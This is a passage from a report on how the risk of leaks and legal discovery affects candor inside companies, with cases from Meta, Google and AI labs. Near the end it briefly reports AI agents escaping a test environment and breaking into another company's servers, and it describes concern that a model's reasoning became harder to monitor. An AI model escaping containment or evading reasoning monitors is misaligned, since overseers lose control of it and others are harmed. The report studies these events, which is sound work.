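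The survey also shows how hard these people are to reach. AIWI advises them to answer on a personal device and a private network. It promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch fake respondents. Cautious respondents may notice the inconsistency, and those most afraid of being traced are the least likely to fill in a survey at all. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees about internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Asking companies is easier, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) puts 16 questions about whistleblowing policies to them. But a company can describe its policy without knowing whether its staff believe in it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI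 safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may also censor themselves in front of outside reviewers.

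## Case reports from technology companies, government and science

Survey respondents may not know or admit that fear of exposure has changed what they say. Some executives have said so explicitly in emails and speeches that later leaked or came out in lawsuits. The fullest records come from Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Both companies develop AI, but these cases mostly concern social media, search and advertising.

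### Meta after the Haugen disclosures

In 2021 Frances Haugen left Facebook (now Meta) with thousands of internal documents. She had worked in its Integrity organisation, which deals with problems such as hate speech and fake accounts. On September 14, The Wall Street Journal used her documents to report that Facebook's researchers had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

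The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed senior colleagues to ask whether the company should change how it researched social issues. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* describes the exchange, which came out in a lawsuit by New Mexico. Zuckerberg said Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". Executives considered several options, the most extreme being to disband the teams studying sensitive topics. They chose to centralise the teams, which would give the company more control over who saw the results.

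*Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021), which draws on interviews and internal posts, reports that the company also withdrew two talks from an internal research summit because they might leak. One was about how researchers could cope with constant bad press. Ten of the 70 talks that went ahead had a second, stricter review. Managers also asked for further review of some Integrity reports before researchers could share them, even in private groups.

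Facebook also made many Integrity discussion groups private. Of its roughly 68,000 employees, just over 6,000 in Integrity and related teams kept automatic access. If each reader had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, as in the earlier example, this would cut the chance of at least one leak from 99.9% to about 45%. But several employees pointed out that the new system would not have stopped Haugen, who had worked in Integrity.

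Most of the dozens of staff comments that Heath read opposed the change. One senior engineer wrote that the rest of the company already understood Integrity's problems poorly and that isolating the discussions would make this worse.

Andrew Bosworth, who was about to become Meta's chief technology officer, argued that closed groups could make people more candid. He said writers would have less need to be "pitch perfect" for readers who already knew the context, and that the alternative was that "everything is open but nobody is talking." The model described earlier also predicts more candor in smaller groups, but nobody has published evidence on whether people at Meta wrote more freely after their groups closed.

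Leaks may not have been the only cause. Bosworth blamed the company's size, which was about 17,000 employees at the end of 2016. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks* (2021), the company said it had been working on the change for months. But TechSpot's *Facebook just leaked its plans to stem its steady stream of leaks* (2021) quotes an internal notice that mentioned a recent increase in leaks about Integrity, so leaks were at least part of the reason.

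### Lawyers and safety research at Meta

Two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta's controls on research had gone much further. Both had studied safety in virtual reality, and Meta had assigned each a lawyer to vet their work. One of the two, Sattizahn (2025), said in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that Meta decided which questions researchers could ask, stopped studies midway, softened finished reports and had recordings and notes destroyed. He also said that Meta had demanded the erasure of evidence that children using its headsets in Germany had faced demands for sex acts.

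*Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) describes a lawyer whose job included making sure that reports would not create "risk" for Meta if they became public. The scrutiny grew so severe that Savage doubted whether reports from early 2022 could have come out even a year later. Meta had told researchers that the restrictions were meant to protect them from being part of any future leaks.

Meta denied the allegations. Serino reports that a spokesperson called them "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". In written answers to senators, Sattizahn called the company's response dishonest (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

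If the two accounts are accurate, the researchers wanted to investigate and record the problems and their employer stopped them, so they were not censoring themselves. The risk of exposure can therefore reduce candor even when employees are willing to take it, because the company also has something to lose and can decide what its staff write.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court read written evidence for part of this account in four internal documents, dated from November 2022 to July 2023. In these documents, Meta researchers told each other what lawyers had advised. In two, the researchers described advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. A third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits.

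Legal advice is not confidential if a company sought it to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* required Meta to hand over the documents because Williams found "probable cause" that this exception applied. Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

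Two California courts disagreed in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception to the same documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, stresses in its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, that the federal court in California found no destruction of evidence, since versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both survived. Meta also said it had deleted no findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July the District's appeals court left Williams's order in place because it was not a clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

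Whether the original reports survived matters a great deal in court but much less for candor, because keeping the original on a server doesn't inform an executive who reads only the edited version.

Some legal editing is harmless or even useful. The Chamber notes in its brief that lawyers routinely tell employees to label speculation as opinion and to avoid legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". A researcher could follow both rules and still tell an executive exactly what she found, unless a lawyer had also told her to remove the finding.

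The reasons in the four documents concern courts and investigators, not the press. But the leak led to congressional hearings and lawsuits, which gave lawyers more to worry about. Even without the leak, Meta may have had commercial reasons to limit the research. Sattizahn says that before Haugen's disclosures, product teams rejected safety measures that might make people use Facebook less.

### Company-wide meetings

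Leaks have also changed what leaders say to their whole staff. In August 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cancelled a meeting about gender shortly before it was due to start. Someone had leaked questions that employees submitted through an internal system. *Google CEO Cancels Town Hall on Anti-Diversity Memo* (Abrams, 2017) reported that some websites then named the employees, and that some of the employees told reporters they had been harassed online. These employees had reason to fear speaking up again even if their managers welcomed questions.

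In November 2019, Google CEO Sundar Pichai reduced the company's weekly all-staff meeting, known as TGIF, to once a month and limited it to products and business strategy. He wrote that a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside Google had made it harder to use TGIF for "candid conversations on important topics", according to Fox Business' *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*.

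Pichai's other reasons included falling attendance and the difficulty of meeting live across time zones, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. Some employees saw the cut as part of a crackdown on dissent, according to a Washington Post article republished by NDTV. Google was already monitoring internal forums and tightening access to documents, and had put two employees on leave during investigations. Leaks could have been both a real problem and a convenient reason to hold fewer awkward question sessions.

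At a Meta meeting in January 2025, Zuckerberg said, "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?" He said he would not discuss some things because talking about them would destroy value. Meta had replaced direct questions with a staff vote on questions submitted beforehand, so that he could address the main themes. It also disabled comments on the live stream and skipped questions that it thought would be "unproductive" if they leaked, according to The Independent. 404 Media, which obtained a recording, noted that much of what he said repeated his public statements.

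This is direct testimony from a leader that leaks made him say less to his staff. Heath writes that until about 2016, Zuckerberg regularly shared sensitive information at weekly meetings and it rarely leaked. But the new format also made it easier to avoid difficult subjects, such as Meta's $25 million settlement with Donald Trump, which he did not mention. Fortune (2025) reported that a Meta executive then threatened to dismiss leakers, in a memo that also leaked. After that, staff had to worry about punishment as well as leaks.

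Zuckerberg's email of September 2021 went to a few executives and was much franker. This fits the prediction that people are more candid with small audiences, though the email and the meeting were more than three years apart and on different subjects. The email was labelled "privileged and confidential", but a court made it public.

### Google and the fear of discovery

Google's messaging habits are the clearest evidence that people will move a conversation to keep it from being used in court, even if nobody leaks anything. In a 2008 memo, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, warned employees against writing down frank ideas that opponents could use against the company. The memo also shortened how long Google kept certain chats. In *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, Edelman, a critic of Google, interprets the memo as having "all but" told staff to move sensitive discussions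 into chats that left no record.

Google later taught a course called "Communicate with Care". The Justice Department alleged in a court filing that Google gave such training to new employees and to teams negotiating the search deals at the centre of the department's case. According to the filing, the training explained how to make an email legally privileged but did not discuss when anyone needed legal advice. Documents from one of the antitrust cases, which 404 Media quotes, include instructions to address an email to a lawyer, mark it privileged and "ask the lawyer a question".

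Meanwhile Google went on deleting many chats after 24 hours. Three judges in separate antitrust cases criticised its handling of internal messages.

| Judge and case | Finding about internal messages | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| James Donato, app store, 2023 | Google intentionally failed to preserve relevant chats and "falsely assured" the court that it was preserving evidence | The jury could assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google |
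| Amit Mehta, search, 2024 | Google went to surprising lengths to avoid a paper trail | No sanctions, because the other evidence was enough to decide the case |
| Leonie Brinkema, advertising technology, 2025 | Google systematically disregarded the rules on preserving evidence and misused legal privilege | No sanctions in the ruling, though the conduct "may well be sanctionable" |

Legal Dive quotes Donato's remark about false assurances. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* collects passages from all three judges and quotes Pichai's admission that he marked emails as privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential".

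Google said it deleted chats to get rid of redundant or trivial data, and it compared some chats to phone calls. An automatic deletion setting doesn't prove that anyone moved a sensitive conversation to chat, and many of the lost messages must have been trivial. But 404 Media collected 22 examples of employees trying to avoid creating evidence. According to Above the Law (2024), Mehta also thought it unsurprising, given Google's habits, that the search case lacked the blunt messages seen in the earlier antitrust case against Microsoft. Google's executives may also have had fewer such thoughts to write down than Microsoft's, which can't be checked against deleted chats.

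Some Google staff had strong reason to expect legal discovery. *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2023) cites one employee who could not recall a time in the previous five or six years without at least one legal order to preserve documents. A former employee remembered ten or more such orders. In the earlier model, q for these people was far higher than the risk of a press leak alone would make it, and it stayed high long enough for them to form cautious habits. Staff at AI labs have similar reasons for caution, since lawsuits have already made some of OpenAI's internal messages public.

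Google's employees may have been fully candid in the deleted chats. The company also trained its staff to write cautiously, so it is hard to tell how many would have been as cautious without the training.

### Two hacked archives

Hackers exposed Sony Pictures' internal emails in November 2014. Newspapers printed executives' insults about film stars and their racially offensive jokes about President Obama's taste in films. Amy Pascal, the studio's co-chair, lost her job a few months later. In April 2015 WikiLeaks put more than 170,000 of the emails in a searchable archive.

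News reports at the time of the Sony hack described Hollywood executives deleting old messages and phoning instead of emailing. This may have been channel shift, but Sony's own staff had little choice at first because the attack had disabled the company's network. The reports were also anecdotes from the most alarming weeks of the story, and nobody appears to have checked later whether executives sent fewer emails. Executives who stopped insulting actors in writing would have become more polite, but not necessarily less candid about anything important.

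In November 2009 a hacker released more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen. Critics used them to accuse climate scientists of manipulating data. In 2010 an independent review led by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, reported that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt but that they had not been open enough.

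The emails are better evidence of fear of exposure before the hack than after it. In May 2008, after someone had used Britain's freedom of information law to request correspondence about a UN climate report, the unit's director, Phil Jones, asked a colleague to delete emails about the report. Interviews with British civil servants found little sign that the law had made them less frank, but Jones's request shows that at least one scientist was worried enough about the law to want emails deleted.

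Some climate scientists have said that they became more careful in email after the 2009 hack, but there is no later archive to check this against. More emails appeared in 2011, but the hacker had evidently copied those in 2009 too, so they don't show how the scientists wrote once they knew outsiders might read their emails.

### Exposure that did no visible harm or improved conduct

Even at Meta, people kept putting in writing views that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not seem to want to hear. When he questioned the value of research on social harms, Javier Olivan, a vice-president, replied that leaks "suck, and will continue to happen", and that trying to understand the problems was still the responsible thing to do. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed. The leak did affect the advice, though, as Olivan also suggested studying fewer topics.

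In the same exchange, the expectation of a leak led Meta to disclose its plans earlier. The executives had planned to announce the reorganised research teams shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something", and Meta announced the change before he testified.

More junior staff also went on writing frankly. Dozens criticised the closed groups on an internal site, even though everyone knew that posts there leaked. More than a year after Haugen's disclosures, with lawsuits already under way, the researchers in the Washington case wrote down what lawyers had told them. Their messages at least show that one huge leak does not silence everyone.

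American diplomats kept using the State Department's Dissent Channel, a formal route for objecting to policy, after messages sent through it had leaked.

Exposure can also improve an organisation's conduct, whatever its effect on internal debate. Savage, though a severe critic of Meta, says that Instagram made educating parents a priority only after Haugen's disclosures. Savage adds that Meta built parental controls for virtual reality only under pressure from regulators, and too hastily. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The leak was only one of several causes of the settlement, which came five years later. Heath had found no meaningful changes to Meta's products two months after the first stories.

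The Sony hack revealed that some actresses earned less than their male co-stars. Jennifer Lawrence wrote in 2015 that learning this had made her angry with herself for giving up too early in negotiations. In her case, the exposure of other people's words led her to speak publicly about a subject she had avoided for fear of seeming difficult.

In 2011, the University of East Anglia published nearly all of the weather-station data behind its temperature record. The hack may not have been the main reason, because the information regulator had ordered the university to release data that an Oxford physicist had requested. Either way, other scientists could then check the work, regardless of how candid the unit's staff were in their emails.

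Most of these gains went to people outside the organisation, such as Instagram's users or rival scientists, while the losses fell mainly on colleagues who could no longer read a discussion or find a record of it. A leak could therefore make a company's products safer but leave its staff less informed the next time they debate a decision. Anyone who judged leaks only by their effect on candor would overlook the safety benefit.

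### Which cases become known

These cases show that some executives cite leaks as a reason for saying less, and that a company may train its staff to write as if a court may later read it. They can't show how common either is. A company where a leak changed nothing would rarely make the news, so published cases probably exaggerate the damage. But they also miss any frank discussion that staff kept secret by moving it to the phone, which biases the record toward understating the damage.

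Nearly everyone who describes these changes has a stake in them. Executives can use leaks to justify taking fewer questions, and whistleblowers may mistake ordinary legal caution for a cover-up. Messages from the time are usually better evidence than later testimony because people wrote them to get something done and seldom had a jury in mind, though an email from someone who had taken Google's training might be an exception.

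Legal discovery in the lawsuits against Meta may eventually help to separate the effect of leaks from the effect of employers' responses to them. It has produced internal messages from before and after September 2021, including some from researchers who stayed at the company throughout. If courts unsealed enough of these messages, scholars could compare how the same people described risks to each other before the leak, in the weeks between the leak and the new restrictions, and after the restrictions began.

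## What has leaked from AI labs, and what staff still say

AI labs have had no leak as large as Haugen's, and no court has published as full a record of their habits as of Google's. Outsiders have scattered memos, chat messages and exhibits, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a growing number of statements that lab staff chose to make in public, often under their own names. Anyone who thinks leaks silence people at these companies has to explain those public statements.

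### Amodei's leaked memos

In February 2026, when Anthropic had about 2,500 staff, Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his "unfiltered" way of talking to them depends on trust. He said companies often need defensive language in public because some listeners interpret things in bad faith, but Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. In terms of the earlier model, he was betting that r, the chance that any one reader leaks, was very small.

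The record mostly supports Amodei. Heath (2026) writes in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei's long messages to employees "almost never leak", and could find only two that had. One was a note from summer 2025 about seeking investors in the Middle East. That leak evidently didn't deter him from speaking candidly, since he still described himself as unfiltered half a year later.

Amodei speaks to the whole company from a written document every two weeks, or about 26 times a year. If two of those 26 documents leaked, the chance of any one leaking would be about 8%. With 2,500 readers acting independently, each would have roughly a one in 31,000 chance of leaking it. This estimate would be lower if it included his Slack posts and higher if it included leaks that no reporter published. At one in 31,000, the woman in the earlier model who stays silent once q passes 30% would post frankly to up to about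 11,000 people. So Amodei's frankness with a large audience is consistent with the theory, provided he judged his readers correctly.

The other leak was much more damaging. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On February 27, President Trump announced the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Within a few hours, Amodei wrote a 1,600-word post to his staff. He told them Anthropic was out of favor partly because he had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", according to Sherwood News' *Amodei told staff that Anthropic was targeted for lack of “dictator-style praise”*. He also called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and its staff "gullible", as Nolan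 (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. The Information published the post on March 4.

Under the earlier model, someone who can tell a calm week from an angry one will say nothing in the angry week. Amodei instead wrote a memo in an angry week, and it leaked. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, wrote that such a memo "would no doubt leak", but this was easier to see two days after the leak.

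Albergotti reports the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) also says the memo jeopardized negotiations. The formal designation reached Anthropic hours after the leak, according to The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026). But Hegseth had announced the designation five days earlier, so it might have come without the leak.

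Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologized on March 5 for the tone of the post, which he said did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also said that Anthropic had not leaked the post. In the statement, he did not mention any change in how he would write to staff.

Some of what Amodei had told his staff held up. OpenAI later acknowledged that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated some of the terms. If he had written with a leak in mind, he could have cut the insults and kept his explanation of why the talks had failed, and his staff would have lost very little.

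But his public statement on the same dispute, made six days later for an audience that included the Pentagon, suggests that he would have cut more than insults. In it he sets out a legal argument, stresses how much Anthropic and the Pentagon have in common, and leaves out his belief that the president wanted flattery. An employee who read only the public statement would not have learned why the chief executive thought the company was in trouble.

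### Whether the memo changed anything at Anthropic

Some investors wanted Amodei to be more careful. The Washington Times (2026) quotes an anonymous shareholder who said any normal chief executive would see the danger of "saying this all in writing". Albergotti hoped Amodei would come out of the episode "more mature and calculating".

The company's habits seem to have continued through the first month. In April Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said on a podcast that he encourages employees to "argue with Dario" on Slack, according to Digital Today. Each employee has a personal "notebook" channel for posting thoughts, which other employees can read. Anthropic apparently kept these notebooks open, whereas Facebook had responded to Haugen by closing groups. But Avasare was promoting the company, and an open channel doesn't show how frank people are in it.

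In October, after the leak of a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, Amodei replied publicly and at length to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticized the company. In the reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei agreed that some of the actions Calvin listed had been mistakes. The leak therefore led indirectly to a more open admission than Anthropic might otherwise have made. He made it to outsiders, though, so it doesn't show what he was telling staff by then.

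Amodei's trust in his readers may be a bigger problem than any one leak. In August, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) cited an Axios report that Amodei worried that new hires were joining for the money. The headline exaggerates, because the report was about motives and not leaks. But by November Anthropic had about twice as many employees as in February. If the original 2,500 each had a one in 31,000 chance of leaking a post and the 2,500 newcomers each had a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that a post leaks would rise from 8% to 28%. Most of that rise would come from the newcomers' higher rate, since the chance would be only 15% if they were as discreet as the old staff.

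### What Altman tells OpenAI's staff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have much less privacy. In January 2026 he told staff on Slack that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was going too far, and the press soon had the text. He also praised Trump's leadership in the message, according to Briefly's *Read Sam Altman's internal Slack message to employees*. He might have written this expecting the White House to read it, but it could equally be his real opinion or an attempt to address employees with differing politics.

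He was less guarded a few weeks later. Axios obtained Slack messages he sent between February 24 and March 2, during the Pentagon dispute. AInauten's *Altman told staff he tried to "save" Anthropic in Pentagon clash* says he presented himself as a peacemaker but complained that Amodei had spent years trying to undermine him. So in the same week each chief executive insulted the other to his own staff, although one of them had far more experience of leaks.

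Altman has also kept telling staff things that reporters want to know. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that he told employees he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising money and building data centers. In another message, he said that progress on self-improving AI might delay OpenAI's stock market listing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. These messages show that leaks haven't stopped him from informing his staff. They are weaker evidence of candor, because a company can hardly hide who runs its safety teams and he doesn't express doubts about a model in either message.

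Neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have said publicly what Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in 2025, that leaks make him say less to them.

### Staff chats at Anthropic

Reporters have seen ordinary employees' messages too. In June 2026 the government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to disable its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Within six days The New York Times had viewed some of the employees' chats. longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) reproduces part of the Times report, in which one employee wrote, "Does anyone know what to believe?" and another asked, "Are we being bullied based on bad vibes?"

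These employees were mostly admitting that they were confused, which the Zurich students became reluctant to do once an observer could read their chat. But the employees probably didn't expect a newspaper to read what they wrote, and the extract doesn't name them. Their questions suggest that their leaders were telling them little. Managers first told them that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that it was a vulnerability in the models. Leaders may have held back because of the March leak, but they were also in the middle of negotiations and may not have understood the government's reasons either.

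Internal documents can also become public without a leaker or a lawsuit. In March, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* describes. Writing only to trusted colleagues makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't protect against a wrong setting.

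### OpenAI's founders in court

The clearest testimony that fear of a leak changed how someone at a lab communicated comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. In 2023, he sent the board's independent directors a memo criticizing Altman, whom he thought they should dismiss. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company over its shift toward profit, and his lawyer questioned Sutskever about the memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email "because I was worried that those memos will somehow leak."

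This is a nearly pure case of channel shift. Sutskever was fully candid with the directors, who could act on what he told them. Worry about leaks affected only how he delivered the document, and his precautions didn't keep it secret, since a lawyer later questioned him about it under oath.

When the lawyer asked what had worried him about a leak, Sutskever called it "a generalized concern". He didn't say whether he was thinking of the press. Altman was still running the company, and a leak to him could have hurt Sutskever at least as much as a newspaper story. Fear of his boss may therefore explain the disappearing email just as well as anything specific to AI labs.

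The case also exposed much older messages. Jurors saw a 2017 email exchange in which Musk, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others discussed a plan for a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The plan would have let Musk appoint four of 12 directors.

OpenAI had already published some of the founders' emails itself to rebut Musk. In one from July 2017, Sutskever estimated that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A rough guess like this helps colleagues plan, but it can look foolish to outsiders years later. Its publication also shows that employees can't count on their employer to keep their words private, because the employer may need them to defend itself.

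Nobody has testified that the trial made OpenAI's staff write less. The founders' emails are frank, but they wrote them to a handful of people at a small nonprofit, long before anyone sued. Comparing them with what OpenAI's leaders write now would require private emails from after the lawsuit began.

### Public dissent by serving staff

Many employees of AI labs say alarming things in public, which they would presumably avoid if fear of exposure dominated life at the labs. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, including some from senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

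That article is mainly about Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation on September 7. He had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race.

Someone who has just resigned has less to fear from his employer than the colleagues who remain, so their responses are more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that staff believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems.

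They said this as Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, when it could do the company the most harm. The State of AI points out that companies about to go public usually spend money to suppress such messages, and it dismisses the theory that Anthropic staged the episode for publicity.

Employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of the two companies had earlier signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse to let the government use their AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Far less has come out about how staff at Google DeepMind or xAI discuss the dangers of their own models. This could mean that they write less about those dangers, leak less, or have fewer reporters in contact with them.

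Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), the Axios report that Wright summarized, gives more detail about the arguments inside the labs. Its sources, some from outside the companies, said staff were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and even whether to train new ones. The companies didn't deny this. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

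People at both labs were raising the most serious objections possible to their employers' plans. But several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. If they were right, staff may have softened the details when reporting to executives, or executives may have heard the details and given them less weight than staff did. In the second case, nobody had failed to be candid. Altman and Amodei had both publicly endorsed calls to slow down, so they had certainly heard the general worry.

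### People with scarce skills

All this dissent might mean that leaks don't silence people at AI labs, or that the people we hear from can bear the consequences of speaking.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, gives good reasons to suspect the latter. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Their pay often vests on favorable terms, and their employers largely let them say what they like on X. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep these researchers.

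They also get results. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized, and employees said they had helped push OpenAI to work with state lawmakers on regulation. In the earlier model, these researchers have a low k, because the company can't easily punish them, and a high v, because speaking up works.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two researchers each gain 10 by speaking and lose 20 if they are exposed. A star has a k of 1, while a colleague whom the company could replace within a month has a k of 8. The star will speak if the chance of exposure is below 45%, and her colleague only if it is below 10%. At the earlier leak rate of 0.1% per reader, the star will post frankly to up to about 600 people and her colleague to up to about 105. In a channel with 300 readers, only the star would post frankly, and people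 who saw her post might conclude that leaks silence nobody.

The way people have spoken fits this explanation fairly well. Most of those who criticized their company alone and under their own names were leading a team or about to leave. Others signed letters with hundreds of colleagues, which makes it much harder for an employer to punish any one of them. Mills's sources spoke anonymously. Named junior employees who publicly dispute a particular decision at their own lab are much harder to find, although reporters would also be less likely to quote them. Curi notes that dissent at OpenAI also has limits, since the company dismissed three employees that autumn whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

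Still, 1,300 signatures are too many to have come only from a tiny elite, so at least some less prominent staff were willing to go public with a serious worry. Results may have encouraged them. Nolan reports that, partly in response to the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated safety incidents.

A third possibility is that much of this speech isn't dissent. Prat's model predicts that people will say whatever observers expect an able person to say, and at Anthropic an able person may well be expected to say that AI could kill everyone. Coxon said that staff there understand the risks. Nolan also notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at 10%, so Hubinger's figure was close to a common view in the field. In the remarks Nolan quotes, neither Hubinger nor Marks repeats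 Coxon's charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, which would have been much more awkward for a serving team leader to say.

A researcher can also post that AI might end humanity without disclosing anything about her employer's next model. But she can't publicly post a specific doubt about a test of that model without breaking her duty of confidentiality, and she may worry about mentioning it in a large internal channel too. Release decisions depend on specific doubts like this, and the public record contains very little evidence about how freely staff raise them.

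### Seniority, speech and admissions of fault

The theory predicts that junior staff will be more guarded than leaders if people mainly care about their reputation for ability, but that leaders will be more guarded if people mainly fear the press. Amodei's memo counts against the second prediction, at least at Anthropic, and the prominence of team leaders among the public critics fits the first. But a chief executive's frank message is usually more newsworthy than a junior researcher's, so we can't judge from leaks which of them is franker on average.

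Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He may be right, since senior staff see more of the unreleased models. However, he can judge colleagues' concern mostly from what they say and do, so he would see the same pattern if junior staff were just as worried but less willing to say so.

One episode at OpenAI allows a small comparison between leaks of speech and leaks of writing. On a Wednesday in June 2026, Altman told staff in a question-and-answer session that the company would first release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The next day he sent them a memo. The Information learned of both. It quoted the memo word for word but had to paraphrase the session from the accounts of people familiar with it, so the news Altman gave there leaked without his exact words. He doesn't seem to have left the awkward part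 out of the memo, which said that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

The theory also predicted that exposure would suppress admissions of fault more than warnings. Lab staff's public statements are indeed mostly warnings, about AI in general or about the race between companies. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence comes closer to an admission, since he works on alignment himself. But he was describing a problem that nobody has solved, which is easier to admit than having missed something in a recent evaluation.

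## Dismissals and other anti-leak measures at AI labs

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers say their dismissals have frightened their remaining colleagues, while OpenAI says it was enforcing its rules on sensitive information. This is the most relevant case at an AI lab to the question of whether the response to leaks silences people more than leaks do, but most of the facts needed to answer that question are still private.

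### The Astra article and the dismissals

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research into the company for six days to investigate, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it.

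METR published its report in late August. On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model and concern that the technique made the model harder to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Researchers would lose that check if a model did more of its reasoning in a form people can't read.

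Korbak had been looking into why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor in this way, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Anyone trying to identify The Information's source would have had reason to consider both of them. But OpenAI hasn't said that the article prompted its investigation.

Forlini reports that the company first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Early press accounts said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

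On October 9, OpenAI added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also said they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In these statements, OpenAI does not accuse them of giving The Information its story.

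### The researchers' letter

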